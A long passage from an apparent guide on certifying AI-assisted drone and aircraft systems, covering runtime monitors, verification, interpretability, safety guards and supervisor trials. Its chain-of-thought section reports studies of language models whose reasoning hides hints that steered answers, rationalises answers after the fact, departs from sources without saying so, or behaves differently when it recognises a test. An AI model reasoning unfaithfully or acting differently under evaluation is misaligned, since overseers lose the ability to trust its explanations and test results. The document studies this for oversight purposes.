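| Two monitors, alarm only if both trigger | 90% | 0.01% | 95% |

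Better detection hardly changes the share of alarms that are real, because almost all the false ones come from the huge number of ordinary decisions. Requiring two monitors to agree removes most false alarms but roughly doubles the miss rate, from 5% to about 10%. The last two rows assume the monitors fail independently, which they won't if both use the same camera.

The effect of false alarms depends on what each alarm triggers. At the 160 adjustments an hour assumed earlier for four aircraft, the first monitor in the table would give the supervisor about two alarms an hour, including a real one roughly every three hours. Supervisors would have to be tested to see whether they still respond properly to the real ones. If each alarm instead triggered an automatic landing, a half-hour flight with 20 adjustments would have an 18% chance of a needless landing, and the hospital would soon stop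 using the drone.

Missed dangerous routes matter more to the safety argument. The company's calculation of one dangerous flight in 100 million hours relied on the monitor missing fewer than one in 1,000 of these routes. If it missed 5%, the rate of dangerous flights would be 50 times higher, or one in two million hours.

A detection rate also depends on the examples used to measure it. Testers need inputs from outside the domain, such as fog, smoke and a dirty lens, but a monitor that detects 95% of those may never detect hail. The company should report the rate for each condition separately and list the conditions it did not test.

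The boundary of the domain can also be hard to define. EXP-05 covers the distribution of inputs as well as their range, so checking each input against its own limits isn't enough. A strong wind and a low battery may each be within limits even though no test combined them. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for VerticalCAS, an aircraft collision-avoidance system under development. It divides relative altitude into 100 bands, each aircraft's vertical speed into 32, and the time to closest approach into 60, which gives more than six million combinations from these four inputs alone.

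Their method leaves out combinations that physics makes impossible or harmless, such as a large difference in altitude seconds before the aircraft pass. In the case study, it cut the space to be verified by roughly 60% and listed the regions that no test had covered. Stefani and colleagues accept that testing a combination doesn't show that the system behaves correctly there. But the drone company could give such a list to its monitor, which would raise an alarm when a flight entered an untested combination.

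### Written reasoning as an explanation

Suppose the company adds an agent built on a large language model to plan each day's deliveries. Many such models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. The text is easy to read and seems to explain the plan, so the company may want to show it to the supervisor and file it for the certifier.

Researchers plant hints to check whether a model's written reasoning reflects what drove its answer. They ask a multiple-choice question, then repeat it with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and faithful reasoning should mention it. Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's 39%.

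Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hints changed the answer to the hinted one in 10,276 of 35,856 runs, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the cases that Young scored this way. Rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear link to size. The kind of hint mattered a great deal:

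| Hint given for the wrong answer | Reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists it as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained it from the answer key without permission | 79.4% |

(The sixth hint, which moved the wrong answer to first place in the list, changed too few answers to compare.) The top row is the most worrying result for the drone, because a planning agent's input will often include its own earlier plans, and these models rarely acknowledged that kind of influence.

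The percentages depend heavily on how researchers score the text. A second scoring method raised Young's overall figure from 69.7% to 82.6%, and Qwen3.5-27B's from 68.3% to 98.9%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this study and 39% in the earlier one, a difference Young attributes partly to more explicit hints. A certifier should ask which hints and scoring rule produced any such percentage.

Young also compared the reasoning with the final answer shown to the user. A rough keyword search found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young calls this suppression, which may be too strong a word, since the model was only told to select an answer. But whether or not it is suppression, a supervisor who sees only the final message would miss the hint's influence, so the drone's recorder should keep the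 full reasoning.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises research showing that a model's written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer, but that models often go on writing after they have settled on an answer. A model probably needs written steps to plan eight deliveries on limited batteries, but may not need them to choose between two obvious routes. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) gives a simple check, which is to replace a step with its opposite. If the answer stays the same, that step was not a reason for it.

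Even an accurate account of a model's reasons can mislead someone who doesn't know the task. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested whether models stay faithful to a source document. On one type of source, 65.1% of Claude Sonnet's reasoning chains contained an argument that the source was misinformation, and the model then departed from it. This reasoning looks responsible to a reader who doesn't have the original instruction. GPT-4o's most common failure was to depart from the source without mentioning it. The company should therefore store the agent's instructions with its reasoning.

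Written reasoning is still useful, but more as an input to a runtime monitor than as proof of a good decision. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring reasoning for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs. OpenAI has since promised to publish such results for its new reasoning models, and tries not to put strong training pressure directly on the reasoning because doing so could make it less informative. The company operating the agent has good grounds to stop a flight if the agent writes "the school is probably empty, so I'll ignore it", but much weaker grounds to let the flight go ahead if it writes "the route avoids all schools".

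The company can also run its own hint test by adding an irrelevant line to the planning notes, such as "the depot manager likes the northern route", and checking whether the agent's explanation mentions the line whenever it changes the route. If the line changed the route as often as Young's hints changed answers, the company would need about 206 runs to get the 59 changed routes needed to support a 95% pass mark. To pass, the agent would have to mention the line in all 59 explanations. A model that did so 89.9% of the time, the best rate in Young's study, would have about a 1 in 500 chance of passing.

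### Evidence from inside the model

Interpretability researchers try to find a model's reasons in its internal activity instead of its text. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes a success in which Anthropic traced the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku and found cases where the model's written reasoning was plausible but made up to fit an answer supplied in advance. This was visible in the traced computation but not in the text.

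Karvonen and colleagues tested whether such tools help in ordinary cases. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the transcript of a model's odd behaviour and a proposed edit to the prompt, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. In some runs, Opus 4.8 could also use one of three tools that read the model's internal activity. None improved its predictions. The tools also did not help when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions, or after Claude Fable 5 had spent a night trying to improve how the tools were used.

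The tools usually identified both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour in question, but hardly ever the link between them. One tool's output included that link explicitly for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. An explanation of an output has to identify its cause, and these tools mostly left users to guess it. The study excluded methods that alter the model's internal activity because they come close to running the experiment itself. Those methods may do better for the same reason.

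The same kinds of tool had done well in earlier studies, where researchers trained a fault into a model and auditors had to find it. Faults that arise naturally may be harder to find, but a company could easily make the mistake of planting a fault in its own component, finding it with the tool and presenting this to the certifier as proof that the tool works.

Developers already publish such evidence about their newest models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reviews Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 and describes how an investigator used interpretability tools to examine transcripts of safety tests. In 43% of them, a judge connected a concrete choice the model made to internal signs that it was treating the situation as a test. This is useful to a certifier because test results are less informative if the system behaves differently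 when it recognises a test. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction. A certifier would need both to decide how far to discount the results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also cautions that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

For now, interpretability is better at revealing faults than at ruling them out. If engineers find that the drone's network confuses snowy hills with storms, and the detours stop when they edit out the snow, a certifier can accept that as good evidence of a fault. One of EASA's goals for explaining models to experts is to help show that the models have no unintended behaviours, but a search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence of that. If a component has a 20% chance of a serious hidden fault, and the tool would find such a fault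 60% of the time, a search that finds nothing lowers the chance only to about 9%.

Even that calculation needs a detection rate, and hardly anyone has one for naturally occurring faults. The drone company could measure its own by keeping a copy of the component from before each repair, giving the copies to analysts who don't know what was wrong, and comparing how many of the faults they find with and without the tool.

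## Proving limits on behaviour and on the interaction

When an interpretability tool finds no fault in a neural network, that is only weak evidence that none exists, because the tool may have missed one. A search that covers every case does not have this problem. Nobody can search everything a large network might do, but a complete search is realistic for some smaller parts of the drone: the modes the supervisor has to track, the rules for choosing between routes, and a simple backup that can overrule the component.

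### Searching every mode

*Formal verification* means proving mathematically that a model of a system has a stated property. In *model checking*, a common form, a program starts from the model's initial state and tries every possible event, then every event that could follow, until it has visited every state the model can reach. If one of those states breaks the property, the program prints the steps that led there.

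One use of this is to find *mode confusion*, in which the operator is wrong about which mode the machine is in. Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, works through a case from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew simulators. A captain cleared to climb to 5,000 feet set that altitude as the limit, which armed a function to level the aircraft off there. Near 5,000 feet, the autopilot switched to a levelling-off mode and disarmed the limit. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the climb rate. This cancelled the levelling off, and since the limit was no longer armed, the aircraft climbed through 5,000 feet. "Oops, it didn't arm," the captain said. The aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet. The only sign that it could miss the limit was that a small window on the display had changed from "ALT" to blank.

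Rushby's model keeps track of the autopilot's mode, whether the limit is armed, and whether the pilot believes a limit is in force. The pilot in the model makes a natural assumption, that an armed limit stays in force until the aircraft reaches it or the pilot turns it off. The property to check is that the pilot believes in a limit exactly when the autopilot is going to respect one. Simplified, the captain's mistake looks like this:

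| Event | Autopilot mode | Limit armed | Pilot believes in a limit | Belief correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Climbing | No | No | Yes |
| Pilot arms the limit | Climbing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft nears the altitude | Levelling off | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pilot adjusts the climb rate | Climbing | No | Yes | No |

The model is small enough to search by hand. Starting from a climb, it can reach seven states in which the pilot's belief is correct, and six events are possible in each, giving 42 cases. Four of them break the property, all beginning while the autopilot is levelling off. In three, the pilot selects another mode, as the captain did. In the fourth, the pilot presses the limit button intending to cancel the limit, but arms it again. A designer could remove all four by keeping the limit in force until the aircraft reaches it. Rushby built the model to explain the method and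 does not claim that it accurately describes the real autopilot.

The checker can also include the display in its search, looking for two states that look the same on the screen but in which the same action, or doing nothing, has different results. Suppose the drone company adopts the rule suggested earlier, that when two aircraft reroute at once, the second circles until the supervisor has dealt with the first. The screen shows "new route" beside both. When the supervisor vetoes the first route, the second aircraft stops circling and follows its new route, but its label doesn't change. A supervisor who thinks the second aircraft is still circling may turn to another task while it flies towards a school. The company could display "circling" while the aircraft is circling or, better, keep it circling until the supervisor approves its route.

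Wang and Pinto (2023), in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, identify mode changes that the operator did not command as a common design flaw behind mode confusion. Byrnes and Sturton (2019), in *Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking*, checked a specification for a driving system and found 52 transitions that broke at least one property meant to keep the driver informed of the system's state. In their review of the field, Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu describe researchers using formal verification to find mode confusion, check the usability of interfaces and check the safety of whole systems.

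### The person in the model

Rushby's model deliberately allows physically impossible sequences, such as an aircraft reaching its altitude before getting close to it. Because the model covers everything the real aircraft can do and more, a problem that never occurs in the model won't occur in the real aircraft either. This reasoning doesn't extend to the pilot, because a real pilot can believe and do far more than the modelled one. A clean result therefore shows only that the autopilot suits a pilot who thinks as the analyst assumed.

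Rushby accepts this and presents the method as a way to find faults that supplements experiments with people. In hardware and communication protocols, a complete search of a simplified model has generally found more problems than partial testing of the real system. That is a good reason to run the search before building a simulator, although the evidence comes from fields that don't involve pilots.

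Of the 12 lines of work on formal operator models that Wang and Pinto compare, five deal with time, three with what the person believes, and only one with probability. Workload, trust and boredom strongly affect how people perform, but they are hard to define precisely or measure directly, and workload has no agreed definition. Models of tasks usually contain only the mistakes that researchers put in. Models of thinking can produce other mistakes, but they are more complex and so harder to search. The logic used for beliefs normally assumes, unrealistically, that people know every logical consequence of what they know, so a supervisor modelled this way would instantly work out that a northern detour crosses a school.

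Adding detail also makes the search much larger. If each of the drone company's four aircraft has seven modes, and the supervisor may believe it is in any of them, there are 49 combinations for each aircraft and about 5.8 million for all four. Rushby describes searches of tens of millions of states as routine in hardware work. But sorting each battery's charge into ten bands raises the total to about 58 billion. Analysts therefore leave out whatever they think doesn't affect the property, and they may be wrong. They can use the model to show that the screen never hides a circling aircraft's mode change, but not that the supervisor will notice the change within eight seconds.

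### Proving what an agent will decide

Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, divide an autonomous system into three layers, because different kinds of decision suit different kinds of proof:

| Layer | What it does | Example for the drone | Ways to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactions | Responds continuously to the surroundings | Holding its height in a gust | Mathematical proofs about the control equations, or model checking of a simplified version |
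| Rules | Follows prescribed behaviour in normal situations | Staying inside the mapped corridor | Model checking, computer-checked proofs and checks during flight |
| Principles | Weighs priorities when no rule fits or a rule should give way | Leaving the corridor to avoid falling on a crowd | Model checking if the reasoning is explicit, otherwise test scenarios |

Human pilots already work this way. They follow the rules of the air in ordinary flying and rely on what they call airmanship in other situations. Fisher and colleagues give the example of an uncrewed aircraft that is about to crash. It should warn air traffic control and cross a forbidden boundary into empty land, because obeying the boundary would mean crashing where people live.

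For the upper layers, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, use a *rational agent*, a program that stores its beliefs and goals explicitly and chooses its actions by written plans. They prove □B¬bad, which means that at every future moment the agent *believes* that nothing bad is happening. In practice, they check that the agent never deliberately makes a choice it believes to be unsafe, whatever combination of information reaches it. They do not prove □¬bad, which means that at every future moment nothing bad happens, because that would require an accurate model of the aircraft, the weather and everyone below.

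Suppose the drone's agent has four yes-or-no beliefs:

- There is a storm on the present route.
- The northern detour crosses an occupied site.
- The southern detour crosses an occupied site.
- The battery is too low to circle.

The agent's plans are to keep going if there is no storm and otherwise to take a clear detour. If neither detour is clear, it circles, or takes the shorter detour if its battery is too low to circle. The four beliefs have 16 combinations, and the agent chooses safely in 15 of them. In the remaining one, there is a storm, both detours are occupied and the battery is low, so the agent knowingly flies over people. Flight tests might take years to produce that combination, but a model checker finds it at once, and the company can then add a plan to land at a prepared site. A full check would also cover beliefs that change in flight.

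If the agent ranks its options, the check can also show that it never picks one when it believes a better one is available. Fisher and colleagues would verify priorities this way wherever a decision-making component represents them explicitly.

The proof doesn't cover false beliefs. If the agent wrongly believes that a school is empty, it may fly over a full playground without breaking the property. Dennis and colleagues say that their guarantees are about the system's decisions, not its effects on the world. But once the proof has ruled out bad choices, the company can concentrate its testing on how often the agent's beliefs are wrong and whether the aircraft does what the agent tells it to.

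A system can also satisfy a badly written property without doing its job. An automated air traffic controller could keep every aircraft safely apart by grounding them all, so Fisher and colleagues want regulators to specify how much traffic the system must handle. The drone company should likewise prove both that the agent avoids schools and that it eventually makes the delivery or lands.

These proofs work because a rational agent has named beliefs, a limited set of options and written plans for choosing between them. A neural network that turns camera images directly into steering commands has none of these, so there is no belief to put into the formula. Some properties of neural networks can still be proved. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool called Reluplex that proved ten properties of early networks for aircraft collision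 avoidance, although the computation it needs grows exponentially with the size of the network. Those networks took a few meaningful numbers as input, such as the distance to the other aircraft, so engineers could write down what should happen for a given range of distances. They can't do the same for camera images, because nobody can write down which patterns of pixels show a playground, for example.

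The drone company therefore has another reason to choose routes by a plain sum of penalties, as suggested earlier. It can prove properties of the sum, but the network that detects clouds and aircraft needs some other protection.

### A guard that waits until the last moment

One form of protection is a *guard*, a simple device that takes over when the complex part of the system gets close to a limit. The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which entered service on F-16 fighters in 2014, is a guard for human pilots. It continually calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it pulled up now, and compares this with a stored map of the terrain. When the path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the aircraft upright and pulls it into a climb. A warning alone would not be enough, because the pilot is sometimes unconscious.

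The designers required the system to do no harm, not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions, in that order of priority. Avoiding collisions is the system's purpose, but it ranks last because the other two requirements limit the harm the system itself could cause. A system that pulled up on faulty data could cause a crash, and one that interrupted low flying could lead pilots to switch it off, leaving them without its protection. The ranking determines what the system does in doubtful cases. For example, the system waits to pull up until a pilot who intended to do so would almost certainly have acted. This avoids nuisance activations but gives up some safety margin.

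In 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a hard turn, and his F-16 went into a steep dive at more than 600 knots. Auto GCAS pulled it out, and the pilot survived. By July 2019, according to Lockheed Martin, which builds the F-16, the system had saved eight pilots in seven incidents, and the count has grown since. This is unusually good evidence for a safety device, because in most of these cases there is little doubt that the aircraft would have crashed without it. The rate of nuisance activations is much harder to find in public sources than the number of saves, so outsiders are less able to judge how well the system meets the requirement not to impede.

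*A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho et al., 2017) provides limited evidence from interviews with F-16 pilots during the system's first year. The pilots generally accepted and trusted the system, and tended to attribute its faults to hardware problems. Their trust increased when the system prevented crashes.

Pilots can also see an activation coming. Two chevrons appear on their display and move together as the aircraft approaches the point of recovery, and the system acts when they meet. This is good transparency by the standards discussed earlier, because pilots can tell what is about to happen in time to prevent it, without having to read anything. But Ho and colleagues found that the cue could change how pilots fly. Presumably a pilot who can see how much margin is left may be willing to use more of it.

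The drone company should consider whether the ranking suits its drones before copying it. A fighter pilot who flies low usually has a reason, and an unwanted climb in combat can be dangerous. An unnecessary turn back by a delivery drone only delays the delivery, so the drone's guard could reasonably rank avoiding schools above not impeding the component.

### Why put the trust in the guard

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) makes the general case for protecting a learned component with a guard that is simple enough to understand. If all we know about a system is that it has run for *n* hours without a failure, the chance that it will run for another *n* is only about even. But if engineers have examined its design and are 95% confident that it contains no faults, the same test justifies expecting about another 10*n* hours without failure.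 This is how aircraft makers can justify failure rates that they could never demonstrate by testing alone. The method depends on understanding the design, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible for learned components at present. They would therefore assume that the learned component will sometimes fail, and rely on the guard.

A simple guard also reduces the independence problem in the drone company's earlier calculation, because a guard with no faults works even in fog. Suppose the software proposes a dangerous route once in 1,000 hours, and there is a one in 10,000 chance that the guard contains any fault. Dangerous flights would then occur no more than once in ten million hours. Littlewood and Rushby showed in 2012 that these two figures can be multiplied without assuming that the software and the guard fail independently. The one in 10,000 figure is hard to justify, and it has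 to cover the guard's sensors and map as well as its software.

Bloomfield and Rushby's clearest example is an uncrewed aircraft that is safe as long as it stays within a defined region of airspace. An ordinary navigation system can detect when the aircraft approaches the boundary, and an ordinary guidance system can turn it back. Neither system needs any information about the AI flying the aircraft.

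For the invented drone, the boundary could run around each school. Suppose the aircraft covers at most 25 metres a second with the strongest permitted wind behind it, the guard checks its position every half second, and the aircraft takes six seconds to stop getting closer. It could travel up to 162.5 metres in those 6.5 seconds. With ten metres added for error in its position, the guard has to act at least 173 metres from the boundary. If these figures are right, the aircraft can't cross, whatever route the component chooses. A wind ten metres a second above the limit could carry it 65 metres too far, so the proof holds only inside the operational design domain.

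The guard can treat every school as occupied, so that it needs no timetable. This makes some deliveries longer, but a late veto then leads to an automatic turn instead of a flight over the playground. The veto is therefore no longer a credited human action. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend this kind of change to the concept of operation where it makes a guard easier to assure. For example, they suggest giving an autonomous shuttle bus its own track so that it doesn't have to recognise other vehicles.

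A guard also introduces hazards. The turn may send the drone back into the storm, or away from one school and towards another, so the guard must have somewhere safe to send it.

### Guards that need to see

The boundary guard works because satellite navigation and a map give it all the information it needs. A guard meant to stop a driverless car from hitting pedestrians has to know where they are, and the car normally finds them with learned perception. Bloomfield and Rushby treat this dependence on learned perception as the main obstacle to their approach. If the guard uses the same perception as the rest of the car and that perception misses a pedestrian, the guard will not prevent a collision, even if engineers have proved its code correct.

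They compare several ways of arranging the parts, including these:

| Arrangement | How far it can be assured | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Learned perception and actions with no guard | Not to a high standard | Everything depends on the learned parts |
| The same, with a conventional backup that has its own perception | Strongly, for the hazards the backup covers | The backup may act too often or too harshly |
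| A guard that checks actions against the learned picture | Not to a high standard | The guard shares any error in the picture |
| Two different learned perception systems feeding one picture, with a guard | Weakly | Both systems may fail on the same hard case |
| Two perception systems, a guard and a conventional backup | Strongly, for the hazards the backup covers | The parts may work against each other |

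Conventional backups for cars are crude. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which automatic emergency braking was somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but useless against sideways collisions at intersections. Some of these backups, like the main systems, use learned perception. A backup can also interfere with good driving. For example, the main system might correctly recognise a cardboard box ahead and prepare to drive over it, but as the car gets closer, the backup detects only an obstruction and slams on the brakes.

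A middle layer can reduce such conflicts. It might also detect only an obstruction, but far enough ahead to change lanes. Nuclear plants have a similar arrangement, in which one system runs the plant, another keeps it within safe limits, and a third shuts it down if the others fail. The strong claim applies only to the shutdown system. The middle layer can be imperfect as long as it makes emergency shutdowns rare enough to be tolerable. Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest having several simple backups, each for a narrow range of conditions, such as radar braking for slow traffic. The car would then need a reliable way to detect which conditions it was in.

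Their argument seems right where a conventional sensor can measure the limit and the machine has a safe way to stop or turn back. It helps much less where the machine has to recognise the danger. The drone company can guard against flying over schools, running out of battery and hitting aircraft that broadcast their position. A paraglider broadcasts nothing, so guarding against hitting one would depend on the camera and the network, with the missed detections and false alarms that runtime monitors have.

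### A table of the network's mistakes

Another approach is to find every mistake a network makes and store the right answer to each. Christensen and colleagues call this a *safety net*, and tested it on two simplified systems that advise pilots how to avoid another aircraft, one by turning and the other by climbing or descending. For both, the correct advice already exists in a huge table computed in advance. But a table for the full-scale system would need at least four gigabytes of memory, and a current flight computer may have about half a gigabyte.

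A neural network can learn most of the table and take up far less storage, but it gets some entries wrong. Christensen and colleagues therefore ran their networks on every point in the table and saved the correct advice wherever a network's output differed. The system checks these corrections first and uses the network only if the situation isn't among them.

| | Turning | Climbing or descending |
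|---|---|---|
| Points checked | About 2.2 million | About 36.5 million |
| Network correct | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of networks and corrections | 4.8 MiB | 223 MiB |

The second system's network gets more than 800,000 points wrong, and the list of corrections takes up 99.4% of the system's memory. With those corrections, the system gives the table's advice at every point. A less accurate network would need a longer list, but the combined system would still match the table exactly. An exact match is a stronger result than any accuracy score, and Christensen and colleagues argue that it satisfies several of EASA's objectives for learned components by design.

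The guarantee applies only at the points in the table. Real aircraft also encounter situations between those points. The system rounds each situation to the nearest point, while the original tables blend the advice from the points around it. An earlier study from 2021 proved agreement over whole regions, though for a more restricted set of situations. The full-scale systems would also be much larger, with roughly 1.2 billion points in each part of the turning system, compared with 53,792 here. If the table gives bad advice, the safety net reproduces it exactly.

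The method requires the right answer for every input, which is rarely available in machine learning. It suits this case because the network compresses answers that engineers already have. The drone company could use the method if its penalty calculation became too large for the aircraft's computer, but not for the cloud detector, because nobody has the right answers for every possible sky.

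## Testing with the people who will use the system

The drone company needs supervisors even with a guard around every school, because the component may send an aircraft over a market that fills a car park on Saturdays and isn't on the guard's map. Model checking can't show that someone watching four aircraft at the end of a shift will veto that route within 28 seconds. To find out, the company has to test supervisors on the system, have the component make mistakes, and count how many the supervisors miss.

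### A trial that the system can fail

In *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) describe a trial of this kind that they ran for the US Army Research Laboratory. Sixty people each guided a simulated convoy of three vehicles through a town while a software agent suggested route changes. Six of its 18 suggestions were wrong, and messages from a commander contained the information needed to spot them. Participants also had to watch camera feeds for hostile figures and answer the commander's questions, with a new message about every 30 seconds. Accepting every suggestion would have been right two times in three, so the trial mainly tested how people handled the six wrong ones.

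The drone company should test with the supervisors it will employ, including new ones and those who work nights. Many published experiments use students, which is reasonable for comparing two displays but not for approving one. The company also has to be stricter about excluding participants. Wright and colleagues left out three people who fell asleep during their sessions and two who could not pass the training test. In an acceptance trial, a supervisor who falls asleep has missed a veto, and the testers should record it as a failure. Leaving out people who cannot pass the training test is fair only if the company would also refuse them the job.

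Test sessions should be as hard and as dull as the real job. Boeing's simulator tests of the 737 MAX left out the alarms that accompanied the real failure, and the drone company would make a similar mistake if it planted every bad reroute on a calm afternoon. In some sessions, a storm should force all four aircraft to reroute at once while the hospital is on the phone. In others, nothing should happen for hours before a single bad route appears.

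Planted errors should resemble the ones the component makes, which the company can collect from its simulations. A route across a crowd marked in red is too easy to spot. Harder cases include a market missing from the map or a false reason on the screen. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) reports a useful refinement from an Australian experiment in which students chose vehicles for missions with a software adviser's help. In 10% of the missions where the advice was right, the adviser made a small miscalculation that did not change its recommendation. Participants who rejected the advice whenever they noticed an error would have rejected some good advice.

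The trial also has to include conditions at the edge of the operational design domain, such as wind just under the limit, thin fog and a slow radio link. A few sessions should go outside the domain to check that the alert appears and that supervisors respond as trained.

Before the first session, the company should write down the number of trials, the pass mark and the grounds for excluding anyone. Otherwise it can keep testing until it gets a good result, or exclude the supervisor who missed the market by deciding afterwards that their performance was unusual.

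### What to measure

Two rates matter most. The correct acceptance rate is the share of good reroutes that supervisors let stand, and the correct rejection rate is the share of bad ones that they veto. Researchers often combine the two into one measure of how well people tell good advice from bad, called sensitivity:

d′ = z(share of good advice accepted) − z(share of bad advice accepted)

Here z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 95% becomes 1.64. A second measure, c, is minus half the sum of the same two numbers. A negative c means that people lean towards agreeing. Three invented displays show what can go wrong when testers report only d′:

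| Display | Good reroutes accepted | Bad reroutes accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 80% | 30% | 1.37 | −0.16 |
| New A | 95% | 30% | 2.17 | −0.56 |
| New B | 95% | 55% | 1.52 | −0.89 |

Both new displays have higher sensitivity than the old one, but users stop no more bad reroutes with A than with the old display, and with B they let through nearly twice as many. Missed bad reroutes are the main danger for the drone, so the company has to report the two rates separately.

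To assess response times, the drone company should measure the share of bad reroutes vetoed within the limit, counting missing vetoes as late. The Australian researchers averaged the times of correct decisions only, which suits their purpose, but an average can be within the limit even when one veto in ten is too late. The simulation should also keep running while people decide. In the convoy trial, it paused from when participants acknowledged a suggestion until they decided, so the results don't show whether they would have decided in time with the convoy moving.

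Testers can measure situation awareness by freezing the task without warning and asking the person what is going on. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) describes an experiment by Selkowitz and colleagues in which the simulation paused when a robot met an obstacle, and participants answered questions about the robot's status, reasons and predicted outcomes. The drone's testers could ask which aircraft has changed its route, why, and what lies under the new route. They should check the answers against the simulator's record, because the screen may be wrong. Freezing ruins the timing and makes people more watchful, so testers should use it in separate sessions from the vetoes. It is mainly useful for diagnosis. If a supervisor missed a veto, the answers help show whether they failed to see the market or saw it and trusted the component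 anyway.

The usual measure of workload is NASA's Task Load Index, on which people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. A high score is a sign that a display works only when people strain to use it. A low score is harder to interpret, because a supervisor who has stopped checking the routes would also report a low workload. Counting mistakes on a second task, such as the hostile-figure task in the convoy trial, gives some evidence that doesn't depend on people's own ratings.

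### How many trials, and how many people

The earlier figure of 59 trials for a 95% pass mark uses the same reasoning as the test-hours calculation. If a display leads to a timely veto in exactly 95% of bad reroutes, the chance of 59 successes in a row is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%, just under the 5% that 95% confidence allows.

This test is hard on good designs. A display that truly works 99% of the time has only a 55% chance of getting through 59 trials without a failure. The company can improve its chances by running a longer trial that tolerates a few failures, provided it chooses the length in advance:

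| Trials | Failures allowed | Chance that a 99% design passes |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 55% |
| 93 | 1 | 76% |
| 124 | 2 | 87% |
| 153 | 3 | 93% |

Trials with users are often much smaller than this. The US Food and Drug Administration's 2016 guidance on human factors in medical devices recommends testing at least 15 people from each distinct group of users. If all 15 succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 18%, since 0.82¹⁵ is about 5%. The guidance draws on research into how many people it takes to find problems, and 15 people have a 79% chance of revealing a problem that affects a tenth of users. Watching 15 supervisors is therefore a good way to discover that the countdown is too small to read, but it gives only weak evidence that supervisors will veto 95% of bad routes.

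The calculation for 59 trials also assumes that the trials are independent, which repeated trials on the same person are not. Suppose one supervisor in ten misreads the map and so misses every bad route. If six people do ten trials each, there is a 53% chance that none of them misreads the map this way, and the system could then pass with a true failure rate of at least 10%. With 59 different people, that chance falls to about 0.2%.

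Real people do differ this much. In the group of 20 that received no reasons from the convoy agent, the average participant accepted 54% of the six wrong suggestions. If each decision had been independent, about one person in 40 would have accepted all six, but six of the 20 did. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of trials per person and r is the correlation between two decisions by the same person. The spread of scores in that group implies that r was about 0.5, so its 120 decisions carried roughly as much information as 35 independent ones. If the drone's supervisors varied as much, and each faced six bad reroutes, the company would need about 34 people and 204 trials to get as much information as 59 independent trials would provide.

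A small company may not have 34 supervisors. If it has 12 and tests them all, it can make a claim about those 12, but it has much less evidence about the next person it hires.

Trials also have to be counted separately for each condition. If six of the 59 trials take place in fog and nobody fails, the failure rate in fog could still be 39%. Making the same claim about fog as about the full set would require 59 trials in fog.

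Comparing two displays requires a different calculation because it tests whether one is better than the other, not whether either is good enough. A display that is clearly better could still fail the 59-trial test. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* calculates that 73 people, each using both displays, would give a 95% chance of detecting a small-to-medium benefit.

### Errors that hardly ever happen

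If there is one dangerous route per 1,000 flight hours and two reroutes an hour, as assumed earlier, about one reroute in 2,000 is dangerous. A supervisor with four aircraft would see one roughly every six weeks. In the convoy trial, by contrast, one suggestion in three was wrong.

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In a 2005 experiment modelled on airport baggage screening, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools among other objects. When half the images contained a tool, they missed 7% of the tools. When one image in 100 did, they missed 30%, largely because they gave up searching sooner. Checking a route on a map is a different task, but the supervisor has the same reason to stop looking carefully, since nearly every search finds nothing.

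Testing at the real error rate is impractical, because it would take nearly 15,000 hours of supervising to produce 59 bad reroutes. The company could instead give each of 59 people one ordinary six-hour shift with a single bad reroute among about 48. That is still about 40 times the real rate, but it tests each person only on their first planted error. After that error, participants know that the trial includes planted errors, so their later vetoes are better evidence about whether they can read the display than about whether they will be looking at it.

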